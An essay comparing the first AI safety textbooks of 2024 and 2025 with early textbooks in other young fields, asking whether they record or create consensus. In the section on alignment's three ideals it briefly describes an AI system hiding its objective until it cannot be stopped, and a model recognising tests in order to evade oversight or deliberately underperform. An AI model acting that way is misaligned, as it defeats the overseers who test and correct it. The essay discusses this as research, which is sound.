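# The first university textbooks on AI safety compared with early textbooks in other young fields

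## Recording agreement and creating it: what textbooks do in young fields

The first university textbooks on AI safety appeared in 2024 and 2025. They include Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, the *AI Safety Atlas* from the French Center for AI Safety, and Travis LaCroix's *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*. AI safety is the study of how to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, accident or loss of control. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people mean it to pursue, though the books' fuller definitions differ.

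In older subjects, a textbook mostly passes on what researchers already agree on. A student who learns Newton's second law from one physics book would learn the same law from another. Authors in a young field may have less agreement to pass on, and where it runs out they have to decide for themselves where the field stops, what its words mean and which problems a beginner should practise on. Were the AI safety textbooks a record of existing agreement among researchers, or an attempt to create it? This matters to students first of all, because someone who meets a definition in a textbook has little reason to suspect that it reflects one side of a dispute.

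Philosophers and historians of science debated how textbooks affect a field long before anyone wrote one on AI safety. Their arguments provide most of the ideas needed to judge how far textbooks in young fields record agreement and how far they create it.

### Kuhn on books, papers and textbooks

Most later writers build on or argue with the account in Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn trained as a physicist before he turned to history. In the late 1950s he spent a year among social scientists and noticed how openly they argued over which problems and methods were legitimate, something physicists and chemists seldom did. He doubted that the natural scientists had better answers. He concluded that they instead had a paradigm, a past achievement that everyone in the field recognises and that supplies model problems and solutions for a time.

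Before a field has a paradigm, its authors write books, and each book starts from the beginning. Kuhn's example is the study of light before Newton. Some writers thought light was particles coming off bodies, some thought it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and others thought it was an interaction between that medium and something the eye sent out. Because they had no common body of belief, each writer had to lay the foundations again. Writers were fairly free to choose observations that supported their theory, and they wrote as much to answer rival schools as to explain nature. The study of electricity in the early eighteenth century was in much the same position. There were almost as many theories as important experimenters, even though most of the experimenters read one another's work.

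Then one school wins. In electricity, the winners treated it as a fluid, and their best argument was Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Franklin's theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, but it was better than its competitors and gave the next generation a common starting point. Kuhn says that after such a victory, the profession ignores anyone who clings to an older view.

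Once researchers agree on a field's foundations, they stop writing books and leave first principles to textbook writers. They begin where the textbook ends and publish short papers that only their colleagues can follow. Kuhn remarks that a scientist in such a field who does write a book is more likely to damage their reputation than improve it.

The textbook also takes over the training of newcomers. According to Kuhn, students of the natural sciences work mainly from textbooks until their third or fourth year of graduate study, practising on problems similar to those already solved in the book. Students of history, philosophy or social science also read classics and research reports, so they keep meeting rival answers that they must judge for themselves. Kuhn called scientific education narrow and rigid, perhaps more so than any other education except orthodox theology. But he also thought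 it prepared students extremely well to solve the puzzles of their field.

In the last and best-known step of Kuhn's account, authors rewrite the textbooks after one paradigm has replaced another, and the new versions hide the revolution. They mention earlier scientists only where the old work looks like a contribution to present problems. For example, chemistry textbooks credit the seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle with the definition of an element. Kuhn points out that Boyle was paraphrasing a traditional definition to argue that elements do not exist. One such slip is trivial, but many together give students the impression that science only accumulates knowledge and never discards any.

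On Kuhn's account, textbooks record the stable outcome of a fight that is already over, and a growing reliance on them always accompanies a field's first paradigm. But his own qualifications are reasons not to treat the AI safety textbooks of 2024 and 2025 as evidence that the field had found its paradigm. In his preface he calls his division between the periods before and after a paradigm "much too schematic". He also says that specialist journals, societies and a place in the curriculum usually arrive with a first paradigm, except in fields such as medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to meet an outside need. Even in the sciences, he adds, these markers had recently gained a prestige of their own. AI safety exists to prevent harm, which puts it closer to medicine than to optics. A university might well want a course on it, and a textbook for the course, because the problem seems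 urgent, whether or not researchers agree about it.

### Fleck and the making of a settled fact

Kuhn explains when textbooks appear more clearly than he explains how disputed papers become settled textbook content. Ludwik Fleck, a Polish microbiologist, had described that process a generation earlier, in a 1935 book on the origin of scientific facts. The book sold about 200 copies, and few philosophers knew of it until Kuhn acknowledged it in the preface to his own.

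Fleck's unit of analysis is the thought collective, a community of people who exchange ideas and come to share a thought style. Engler, Renn and Schemmel, in *Ludwik Fleck, Entstehung und Entwicklung einer wissenschaftlichen Tatsache*, quote him as defining this style by a readiness to perceive in a particular direction. The members find the same problems interesting, treat the same judgments as evident and use the same methods. People acquire a style from others, and Fleck thought philosophers had badly underrated this. In a 1933 letter to the Viennese philosopher Moritz Schlick, he objected to the doctrine that all knowledge comes from the senses and wrote that most of what people know comes from textbooks.

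Ludwik Fleck sorted scientific writing into four kinds according to its readers, as Stuckey, Heering and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Philosophical Works of Ludwik Fleck and Their Potential Meaning for Teaching*. Specialists write journal science for each other, and it is still flexible and full of argument. Handbook science is the more settled body of tested results that the general experts in a field share. Textbook science introduces novices to the field. Popular science serves educated amateurs, and by that stage the proofs have gone and only confident statements remain.

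The decisive step comes between the journal and the handbook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwik Fleck* says that generalists choose the most useful of the specialists' provisional claims, make them fit together, and pass the resulting system to the next generation in textbooks. Fleck wrote, "The textbook changes the subjective judgment of an author into a proven fact." Later researchers build on that fact and use it to interpret new cases. The group becomes stable because its new members have learned to see the same things, and because the system promotes some research problems and drops others.

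Fleck's favourite example, syphilis, shows how the choice of definition can affect what doctors conclude. At different times, doctors defined it as a "carnal scourge" and as the disease that mercury treats. If mercury fails to help a patient, a doctor using the first definition concludes that mercury sometimes fails against syphilis, while one using the second concludes that the patient has something else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fleck did not think that anyone chooses such definitions freely, since they develop along with the thought style around them. But once a handbook fixes a definition, certain conclusions follow for everyone who learns from it.

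This gives a textbook author more to do than Kuhn's account suggests, because selecting and harmonising require judgment. Fleck assumed that a large body of general experts supports this judgment. In a democratic science, he wrote, it belongs to "a numerous council", and no individual makes it alone. A young field may not have much of a council yet, so the author's own selection could acquire the same authority in print without the same backing. This seems to be the main way a textbook might create an agreement while appearing to report one. This extends Fleck's argument, and his detailed evidence concerns a disease and the blood test for it. What he wrote about textbooks is closer to theory than to a finding.

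### The historians' reply

Historians who specialise in textbooks think even this understates the role of textbooks. Simon, in *Textbooks*, complains that other historians have valued these books for reflecting knowledge, "but seldom for their agency in transforming it". Bensaude-Vincent, in *Textbooks on the Map of Science Studies*, goes further and argues that teaching determines how scientific knowledge is divided into disciplines.

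Part of Bensaude-Vincent's reasoning comes from the nineteenth-century philosopher Auguste Comte. He argued that nobody can retrace in one lifetime all the steps by which humanity reached its present knowledge, so teachers must rebuild that knowledge in an order of their own, which he called the dogmatic order as opposed to the historical one. Whoever arranges a chemistry course, for example, has to decide what counts as chemistry and what to leave to physics, and the history of discovery doesn't settle this. Bensaude-Vincent agrees with Kuhn that textbooks matter a great deal, but she criticizes him, Comte and the French philosopher Gaston Bachelard for never considering that the readers of textbooks might affect what a discipline contains.

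Her main example is chemistry in the decades around 1800. Antoine Lavoisier had explained burning as combination with oxygen, whereas an older theory held that burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston. Bensaude-Vincent draws on three studies of how Italian, Spanish and Portuguese textbooks presented the change. Only a minority of chemists saw it as wholesale, although historians have long treated it as a model revolution. Many of Europe's chemical communities described and spread Lavoisier's work as a partial change. Textbook authors outside the leading countries took what suited local purposes from several places and built their own framework, rather than importing a finished doctrine.

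A defender of Kuhn can answer the first half of this by pointing out that he predicted textbooks would make science look continuous, as these do. But these authors were describing a change still under way, which favours Bensaude-Vincent's reading, and she notes that most recent scholarship on Lavoisier has come to a similar view of that change. The second half is harder to reconcile with Kuhn's view, because authors who assemble a framework for their readers are doing more than passing one on. The example concerns many authors in several countries, however, so it does not show that a single textbook can make a discipline.

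Part of the disagreement is also about what counts as a textbook. Kuhn accepted that books can create fields. He wrote that before textbooks became common in the early nineteenth century, classics such as Newton's *Opticks* and Lavoisier's *Elements of Chemistry* defined a field's legitimate problems and methods for generations. In his account, their achievements were striking enough to draw people away from rival schools and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to work on. Bensaude-Vincent lists the same book by Lavoisier among textbooks by famous scientists. If it was a textbook, then at least one textbook created a consensus, and Kuhn avoids that conclusion only by calling the book a classic.

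Unlike some recent readers, Bradner (2024), in *“Textbook Science” before and after Structure*, finds two compatible claims in Kuhn, that textbooks give a misleading account of how science reached its results and that they drive normal science, the everyday research done under a paradigm. Fleck's account of how textbooks stabilise a group helps explain the second claim. On this reading, even a conservative textbook affects its field by sustaining an existing tradition, though this is much less than founding a discipline.

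Other critics accept Kuhn's account for physics but dispute how widely it applies. *A Research on Kuhn’s Theory of Science Textbooks* (Wang, 2020) collects their objections. Marga Vicedo studied recent psychology textbooks and found authors using them to explore new knowledge, much as they would use a journal article. Adam Shapiro, who works on school textbooks, observes that publishers also rewrite them when the purpose of teaching changes, even without a revolution in the science, and that teachers and administrators choose the books that students read. Both objections are relevant to AI safety, whose textbooks cover ethics and policy as well as computer science. Kuhn drew his rule mostly from physics and astronomy, so it probably needs adjustment to fit them.

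### Two ends of a scale

A consensus-recording textbook sets out what most researchers in a field already accept. A consensus-creating textbook proposes a boundary, vocabulary or method that researchers do not yet share. "Consensus-creating" describes what a book proposes when it is published, so the term applies whether or not readers later adopt the proposal.

Recording agreement and creating it are two ends of a scale, and probably no real textbook is at either end. Even the most conventional physics author chooses an order of topics, and even the most innovative author has to write mostly in words that readers know. Five features help to place a book on the scale.

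| Mark | Nearer to recording | Nearer to creating |
|---|---|---|
| Rival schools | Members of opposed schools could all accept the text | Only one school could |
| Disputed claims | The author flags them | The author states them as settled |
| Definitions | Researchers already used them | They are new with the book |
| The author's own earlier work | It supplies little of the content | It supplies much of the framework |
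| Competing books | Several cover the same ground in much the same way | None does, or each maps the field differently |

Researchers can accept the same textbook while still disagreeing on some questions. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that electricity was two fluids, rather than one as Franklin had held, and electrical researchers stayed divided on the point for many years. But they soon concluded that no experiment could distinguish the two versions, and according to Kuhn both camps kept using Franklin's theory. They could have shared a textbook, which would have been impossible for the schools of a generation earlier because they disagreed about which electrical effects were fundamental.

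A textbook can record the state of its field even when researchers disagree, as long as it reports the disagreement fairly. Wang cites Mary Smyth's finding that psychology textbook authors write confidently about biology, physiology and statistics but tentatively about psychology itself. By the mark about disputed claims, these authors are recording. A contested claim stated as fact suggests instead that a textbook is creating agreement. Identifying such a claim requires outside evidence of what researchers in the field believe, because the text alone doesn't show whether it is contested.

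Comparing a textbook's definitions with earlier ones means checking their meaning as well as their wording. Kuhn held that a verbal definition has little scientific content by itself and gains its full meaning only when a text connects it to other concepts, procedures and worked applications. An author can therefore keep the wording of a familiar definition but change its meaning. An author can also give a new name to an idea that researchers had used for years, so an unfamiliar term is only a first hint that a textbook is creating agreement rather than recording it.

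Franklin's book on electricity reported his own research, whereas someone writing a modern physics textbook is nearly always explaining other people's. In a small new field, the few people able to write a textbook have probably done a good share of the research, so frequent self-citation is only weak evidence that the book is creating agreement rather than recording it. The evidence is stronger when the chapter plan and main categories come from the author's previous papers.

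When competing textbooks repeat one another, it is a sign that their field has a shared body of knowledge. Bensaude-Vincent reports that Bachelard thought physics textbooks were repetitive and strictly controlled, roughly as one would expect if their authors drew on shared knowledge. A lack of competing books is less informative. Textbooks are commercial products, and a subject may have only one because too few students take it to pay for a second. When several books each define the field's boundary differently, at most one of them can be recording a boundary that researchers already share.

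Different marks can place the same book nearer to recording agreement or to creating it, and there is no obvious way to combine them. Lavoisier's *Elements of Chemistry* is an example. Kuhn observes that Lavoisier changed the significance of "element" in chemistry without changing its verbal definition, which had ancestors as far back as Aristotle. Judged by wording alone, the book would fall near the recording end. But its chemistry rested heavily on Lavoisier's own research, and by that mark it belongs about as far towards the creating end as a textbook can go.

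## The AI safety textbooks of 2024 and 2025

Hendrycks, the French authors and LaCroix gave much the same reason for writing their AI safety textbooks. Hendrycks thought that knowledge about AI risk was fragmented, the French authors complained that courses relied on a patchwork of links, and LaCroix could find only material that was too advanced or scattered across journal articles. The instructor of a winter 2024 university course on alignment, who was not involved in any of the textbooks, similarly wrote in *About This Course* (2024) that many of the field's foundational ideas were "scattered across the Internet" in forms that were hard to absorb or evaluate. The instructor estimated that this was only the fifth time anyone had taught alignment as a regular course at a major university. All but one of the others had started in the previous six months.

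Scattered material is a good reason to write a textbook whether or not the researchers who produced it agreed. The origins and stated aims of the three books give a first indication of how far each author was recording existing agreement or creating it.

### Hendrycks: old frameworks for a new subject

Dan Hendrycks is a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Before the textbook, he helped develop the GELU, a mathematical function in many neural networks, and MMLU, a widely used test of language models.

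The Center for AI Safety released the book free online in spring 2024, together with a free course that used it. According to the organisation's launch post, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, the first round would run from July to October and take about five hours a week. Participants would spend nine weeks in small discussion groups and then four weeks on their own project. The book therefore had readers in a course from the start, although the author's own organisation ran it.

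Hendrycks uploaded a 603-page version to arXiv on 1 November 2024 and revised it two weeks later. CRC Press, part of Taylor & Francis, followed with a print edition of about 540 pages, dated 2025. The electronic edition is open access. Anyone may copy it for non-commercial purposes, but the licence forbids sharing altered versions.

CRC Press recommends the book to advanced undergraduates and postgraduates taking courses on AI safety, ethics or policy. Hendrycks wrote for a wider readership. He assumes no background in AI or philosophy, uses formulas only in a few places where they make a claim more precise, and tells readers they can choose which chapters to read.

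Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* lists three main goals in its introduction: "consolidating fragmented knowledge on AI risk", making the core ideas more precise, and making the subject easier to enter. Hendrycks also has a more ambitious purpose than recording existing knowledge. He thinks most people approach AI risk with conceptual models they have never spelled out, and that these models strongly affect what they do about it. He wants to replace them with "explicit, time-tested models" from engineering, economics, biology, philosophy and the study of complex systems.

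One example is the Swiss cheese model, which safety engineers use to explain accidents. Each layer of protection has holes, like a slice of cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Another is the prisoner's dilemma from game theory, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Hendrycks uses game theory to explain how companies or countries developing AI could come into conflict or fail to reach outcomes that would suit them all.

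These frameworks make the book hard to place on the scale. An economist could accept everything a textbook teaches about the prisoner's dilemma and still doubt that AI companies are in one. So a chapter may record what game theorists agree on while proposing something new to people who study AI. Hendrycks points out that no earlier text had combined the disciplines he draws on, so at least the combination was his own. He also hopes that the chapter on complex systems will give readers "a useful vocabulary" for discussing many kinds of system, which suggests that they didn't already share one.

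Hendrycks writes that AI risk research is too new and moves too fast for one readable book to cover every risk and possible solution. He therefore chose the concepts that he and his collaborators found productive, and he hopes others will use the book as a starting point for developing their own picture. He left out many present harms, such as misinformation and breaches of privacy, because he thought other writers already covered them well, and focused on large and sometimes irreversible threats from advanced systems.

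This is a frank statement about coverage, but it is less useful as a warning about controversy, because a student who knows that the book is incomplete may still assume that experts agree on what is in it. An endorsement at the front by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, is more helpful. He calls the book the most comprehensive exposition of the case that AI raises catastrophic risks, and recommends it even to people who disagree with some of its arguments. Professors don't usually recommend introductory physics textbooks this way, so students can tell from his wording that some of the book's arguments are disputed.

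### The Atlas: from a reading list to a textbook

The *AI Safety Atlas* started as an attempt to improve on the syllabus of AI Safety Fundamentals, a programme from BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses. In the programme, small groups met each week to discuss a reading list of blog posts and papers. Student groups at many universities copied or adapted the list.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Markov Grey both borrowed from it. Since 2022 Segerie has taught the Turing Seminar at ENS Paris-Saclay and ENS Ulm, two elite French institutions. Segerie (2026) describes the seminar as the first accredited university course in the European Union on the safety of general-purpose AI. Grey, a writer, had been a participant and a facilitator in the BlueDot groups. In 2022 Grey began writing a one-page summary of every item on the syllabus for people who couldn't keep up with the reading, and the summaries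 spread informally from group to group.

Grey and Segerie posted their first funding application in 2024 on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support. They reported that about half of the participants in Grey's groups tended to drop out by the fourth week, and that by the end only two or three out of ten or twelve still came regularly. Participants complained most often about the pace and about estimated reading times that were far too short. Posts written for insiders assumed ideas from other posts, which linked to others in turn, so one link usually meant several readings. Grey and Segerie were asking for money and had a reason to make the existing courses look bad, but their main complaint matches that of the instructor in winter 2024, who had nothing to gain from their project.

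In October 2023 Grey, under the name markov (2023), began posting draft chapters of the book as a series called *AI Safety 101* on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI safety. Students in the Turing Seminar and participants in ML4Good, a bootcamp that Segerie had founded, read early versions, and the authors revised the text after seeing where readers got confused. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which Segerie co-founded in March 2024, became the project's home.

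One draft chapter suggests that Segerie wanted a textbook to help unify the field. In May 2024 he posted the third chapter, *AI Safety Strategies Landscape* (2024), with a note explaining that he had seen no major breakthroughs in alignment over the past year and wanted to "consolidate what I know". The draft described alignment research as a mix of agendas "that need more unity", some of which looked hopeless to researchers working on others. Segerie reported this disagreement honestly but treated it as something to fix. One reader objected that, with so much uncertainty about the risks, a mix of agendas was exactly the right approach. The objection applies to any textbook meant to create consensus in a young field, since agreeing too early may close off a line of research that would have worked.

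The first money came from Ryan Kidd, who had a discretionary budget from Manifund. Kidd gave the minimum the project needed to go ahead, so that Grey could work on it full-time for six months. He thought it fairly unlikely that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, would support it. Open Philanthropy eventually did, and the Atlas website lists it as the funder, although CeSIA had earlier announced that most of the money came from Kidd.

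Kidd explained that he thought the field should grow ten- to a hundredfold over the next ten to twenty years, and that student groups would drive much of this growth if they had a ready-made curriculum. He saw no reason why BlueDot and the Center for AI Safety should be the only organisations supplying one. He also liked the plan to publish the text under an open-source licence, which would let others copy and modify it. There is no sign that he pressed for the text to simplify the field's disagreements, as a donor who wants many newcomers to start contributing soon might. His main advice on content was to find more editors with experience in strategy and governance.

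Grey, Segerie and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Atlas*, list four authors, the other two being Jeanne Salle, who has also taught the seminar at ENS Ulm, and Charles Martinet, CeSIA's head of policy. Vincent Corruble, a professor at Sorbonne University, and Fabien Roger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, advised them. By September 2025 the website had nine chapters:

1. Capabilities: how far and how fast AI systems may improve.
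2. Risks: what could go wrong as they do.
3. Strategies: an overview of ways to reduce those risks.
4. Governance: what companies, states and international bodies can do.
5. Evaluations: how to test whether a system is dangerous.
6. Specification: why it is hard to tell a system what people want.
7. Generalization: why a trained system might pursue a goal that nobody intended.
8. Scalable oversight: how to supervise a system on tasks that people can't easily judge.
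9. Interpretability: how to work out what is happening inside a model.

The first application listed ten chapters, including one on agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means to have goals and make decisions, which is missing from the Atlas. By early 2025, when the authors applied to Manifund again, they listed this chapter as an extra that they would write only at the highest of four funding levels, €183,000 for a year. Funding therefore partly determined whether students of the Atlas would learn that agent foundations is one of the field's main topics, though readers could easily mistake the omission for a judgment about the research.

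The textbook's introductory chapters and its chapter on governance are meant for any reader, while the technical chapters are for students who want to become engineers or researchers. According to the first application, these students would be able to "hit the ground running" after reading the whole text.

The Atlas explains its purpose with the idea of "interpretive labor", which Chris Olah and Shan Carter wrote about in 2017. Somebody has to do the work of making an idea understandable. If the writer doesn't, every reader has to do it separately, and a field can build up a debt of badly explained research. The Atlas was meant to reduce this debt. The project's home page, CeSIA's *AI Safety ATLAS*, says the project turns scattered research into "clear, systematic knowledge", which is close to a definition of a textbook that records a consensus.

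Two other aims in the applications fit this description less well. Grey and Segerie had noticed that papers use a confusing range of terms for related ideas, such as "reward hacking", "specification gaming" and "proxy gaming". They proposed to clear up many of these confusions and to produce a reference "not only for newcomers but also for existing researchers". A book that tells researchers how to use their own terms does more than report how they already use them. The second application also describes a hope to shift the Overton window, the range of ideas that people consider acceptable in public debate, by explaining immediate and long-term risks clearly, which is an advocate's goal as much as a teacher's.

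Both applications had to explain why the field needed a second textbook when Hendrycks's already existed. They called the two books complementary. They described Hendrycks's as a broad overview for readers of any background, and said the Atlas would examine current research agendas in depth and pay more attention to proposed solutions. Kidd agreed, and thought that Hendrycks's book worked mainly as an introduction. Their claim that Hendrycks covers alignment and robustness in a single subsection overstated the contrast. Each topic has its own section of more than a dozen pages, although both sections are in one chapter, while the Atlas has separate chapters on specification, generalization and oversight.

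The Civic Tech Field Guide's entry for the *AI Safety Atlas* (2025), last edited in July 2026, lists the project as active, with courses, guides and videos as well as the text. Segerie's 2026 CV describes him as the Atlas's scientific director and includes two papers that he and Grey published in 2025, one on AI risks and the other on safety evaluations, both subjects of Atlas chapters. Textbook authors more often turn papers into chapters, but Segerie and Grey had drafted these chapters by early 2025, so the papers probably came out of the textbook. The overlap between the Atlas and their research is therefore weak evidence that they wrote the book to promote earlier work.

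### LaCroix: a textbook with a thesis

Travis LaCroix came to the subject from philosophy. He was a postdoctoral fellow under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, then assistant professor of ethics and computer science at Dalhousie University in Canada from 2021 to 2024 (LaCroix 2026, *Curriculum Vitae*). At Dalhousie he developed a course on computing and society but could not find a suitable textbook. He told Durham University, his present employer, that he decided to write one for students and researchers in several disciplines. He had already written the ethics chapter for Simon Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning*, a technical textbook published in 2023.

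Broadview Press published the result, a 354-page book, in spring 2025. Unlike the other two books, it isn't free, though lecturers can request an examination copy. The publisher recommends it to undergraduates in the humanities or the sciences, and says it blends "pedagogical and scholarly aims" so that researchers can use it too.

The scholarly aim of LaCroix's *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (2025) is to change what people mean by the value alignment problem. Most authors define it as the challenge of making AI systems pursue goals that match human values, and many of them worry chiefly about systems far more capable than any person. LaCroix starts instead from a problem in economics that arises when one party delegates a task to another, as a client does with a lawyer. Under his definition, bias, opacity and loss of privacy in existing AI systems are all cases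 of misalignment, and he leaves superintelligence to an appendix. He still considers the problem urgent because, as he said in the Durham interview, a handful of powerful actors control how companies develop and deploy AI.

Rune Nyrup, a philosopher of science at Aarhus University, gave LaCroix's book a mostly favourable review in *Travis LaCroix’s Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (Nyrup, 2026). He praised its clear explanations but found that its aims of introducing the subject and redefining it conflict. LaCroix acknowledges some of this in his preface. Nyrup was well placed to judge the book because he also teaches compulsory ethics courses to computer science undergraduates, the kind of students for whom LaCroix first designed his course.

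The argument makes the book less flexible for teachers. Most chapters use LaCroix's definition and its three parts, so Nyrup would probably not assign a selection of them without also assigning Chapter 3, which introduces the definition, or spending class time on LaCroix's overall project. Only the first two chapters, on the history of AI and on how machine learning works, can easily stand alone. The book suits a course built around LaCroix's view of the field but is awkward for teaching the same topics within another framework.

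The book's teaching purpose also weakens its argument. Most chapters are brisk surveys, and one covers a dozen topics, from autonomous vehicles to copyright and human flourishing, in twenty pages. Nyrup found that this left many of the original arguments "merely sketched or gestured at" between the surveys. A monograph would have had room to develop them and answer objections.

The two aims conflict most clearly over topics that belong in the course but not in the theory. An ethics textbook for computing students should discuss environmental damage and the exploitation of workers, and LaCroix does so under the heading of people whose interests in a system differ. Nyrup asks readers to imagine a child who has never used the technology and dies in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips. Her death is a grave injustice, but it seems wrong to describe it as a problem about delegating tasks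 to AI, when part of the injustice is that she had no say in the delegation. I suspect many textbook readers would miss this difficulty because they would see only that the theory included an important topic.

LaCroix's book is closely tied to his own research. Before the book, he had written articles on testing the ethics of AI systems with moral dilemmas and on the role of language in value alignment, and he returns to both subjects in later chapters. In 2026 he published a conference paper that develops the structural definition further.

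### A first placing on the scale

Judged by its stated aims, LaCroix's book belongs furthest towards the creating end. He rejects the standard definition, offers another, and defends it with his own research. Both philosophers quoted on the publisher's page praise the novelty of the ideas, which suggests that the book does more than summarise a field. In a line that Nyrup quotes, LaCroix calls it "the first word on the subject, rather than the last".

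Hendrycks belongs somewhere in the middle. Much of what he teaches was standard in other disciplines long before anyone applied it to AI, but he wants people who think about AI risk to adopt it in place of their current models. Some of this may only spell out what they already half believed, while the rest would really change how they think. The introduction alone isn't enough to tell how much of the book does each.

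The Atlas comes closest to recording the field, since it mainly promises to explain other people's research. But it also plans to tidy up the field's terms, and Segerie wants more unity, both of which go somewhat beyond recording.

All of this is provisional, because Grey and Segerie were writing for donors and Broadview for buyers, and authors who sincerely intend to summarise a field may still reshape it. The three books may not even be about the same field. When Durham University asked LaCroix how his book differed from others on the topic, he named two works for general readers, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*. He didn't mention Hendrycks's textbook, which had been free online for about a year.

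Even when a textbook's authors create little, students may find it hard to notice what they did create. LaCroix tells readers in his third chapter that the definition is his and that most authors use a different one. Readers of the Atlas expect a summary of existing research, so they may be less likely to notice when its authors choose between competing terms. Fleck's concern about an author's judgment turning into a proven fact could therefore apply most strongly to the Atlas, even though its authors set out to create the least.

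## How much agreement there was to record

Grey and Segerie promised to explain other people's research, but their *AI Safety Atlas* would be a record of shared knowledge only if those people largely agreed. Most of the best evidence of agreement appeared after Hendrycks released his book in spring 2024. The first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, and the first Singapore Consensus followed a few months later, at about the time LaCroix's book went on sale.

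### One word for three ideals

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers use "AI alignment" for at least three ideals, and that progress towards one can set back another. They distinguish the ideals by what people want to align and with what.

| Ideal | What people want to align | With what | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | A system's behaviour on tasks that people can measure | What its developers intend | A chatbot ignores its instructions |
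| Social judiciousness | A system in use, together with its social setting | An outside standard, such as fairness | A recommendation system works as designed but polarises its users |
| Takeover avoidance | What a very capable future system would try to bring about | Goals that don't lead it to take control from people | A system hides its objective until nobody can stop it |

Most users of AI would probably take "alignment" to mean task reliability. When OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, it described language models as not aligned with their users because they could be untruthful, toxic or unhelpful. But "AI alignment" first referred to takeover avoidance. Jha and colleagues trace the phrase to about 2016 and to researchers worried about future systems much more capable than people. Over the next few years, academics and companies applied it to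 problems they already had.

Their main example of a conflict is an attempt to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with apparent confidence. Researchers who care about social harms have good reason to want fewer of them, because people may believe and repeat what a chatbot tells them. Researchers who fear an AI takeover might object to the improvement unless it came with specific countermeasures, because a model that makes fewer mistakes about the world may also understand its own situation better, including when people are testing it. If its goals were bad, it could use that understanding to evade oversight or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

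This reflects a difference over where harm comes from. A takeover would require a very competent system, so anyone trying to prevent a takeover has to worry about competence itself. Social harms can also come from competence, as when a government uses a persuasive chatbot for propaganda, but they often come from incompetence. Police forces, for example, have used predictive software that learned shallow or biased associations from its data.

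Jha and colleagues find another conflict between getting a system to do what people want and keeping it from doing what they don't want. They concede that the two goals are logically equivalent, but in practice developers can check a fixed task far more easily than they can check every way a system might go wrong. To illustrate how a model could improve at mathematics while becoming less truthful, they point out that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than its earlier GPT-4.5.

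Jha and colleagues support the hallucination example with an argument, not a measurement, and they leave open how much reducing hallucinations would increase a model's ability to scheme. They also go too far when they infer that no single ideal can cover all three meanings of alignment from the fact that some interventions help with one and hurt another. Doctors who prescribe opioids have to trade pain relief against the risk of addiction, but that doesn't show that medicine has two incompatible ideals. A textbook could cover all three meanings without contradiction if it explained the trade-offs.

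They argue more persuasively against the reply that the ideals rarely conflict in practice. They accept that filtering harmful material out of training data, or letting outsiders test a model, could serve several ideals at once. But an official who orders an "alignment audit" might get a test for demographic bias when the worry was that a system could copy itself, or the reverse. They also point out that almost nobody wants AI to take over, so researchers who set aside the goal of preventing a takeover must do so mainly because they find one implausible. At least part of the dispute is therefore about facts, and a textbook can present the evidence even if nobody can yet settle the question.

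### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

Another way to look for divisions is to see who works with whom. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model, in that order, to pick out the 6,442 about AI safety or AI ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and just 609 matched both.

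Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations among authors with at least two of these papers stayed within one community. They also found that 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

Roytburg and Miller call this a schism, which seems too strong. By their own classification, 51% of authors with at least two papers had done some work on both sides. They conclude that contact depends on a small elite, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the communities. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network. Co-authorship is also only indirect evidence about opinion, since people who have never written a paper together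 may agree on nearly everything.

Still, known disagreements would help explain the separation. Critics of safety research argue that it draws money and attention to unlikely catastrophes and away from people whom AI already harms, many of them from marginalised groups. Critics of ethics research say that engineers can't easily turn a call for justice or inclusion into a change to a model.

Roytburg and Miller drew their 114 safety keywords partly from Hendrycks's textbook. Two graduate researchers, one in safety and one in ethics, checked the lists, so the book alone didn't determine the result. But less than two years after its release, other researchers were using it to decide which papers counted as AI safety, so their study isn't fully independent evidence that Hendrycks described the field correctly.

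### How researchers wrote down what they shared

An alignment survey by Ji and colleagues, later published in *ACM Computing Surveys*, was circulating in 2023, before any of the three textbooks. The survey divides the subject into forward alignment, which means training systems to be aligned, and backward alignment, which means evaluating and governing those systems and then updating the requirements for the next ones (Großmann, 2026, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*). It is evidence that one team could fit a large and varied literature into a single scheme. But the researchers covered by a survey, like those covered by a textbook, don't have to accept its scheme.

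The International AI Safety Report involved many more people. Governments asked for it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), had a writing team of more than 30 people and went through several rounds of review by specialists, companies and civil society groups. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of the advisory panel. The writers had full discretion over the text and used reviewers' comments where they thought appropriate.

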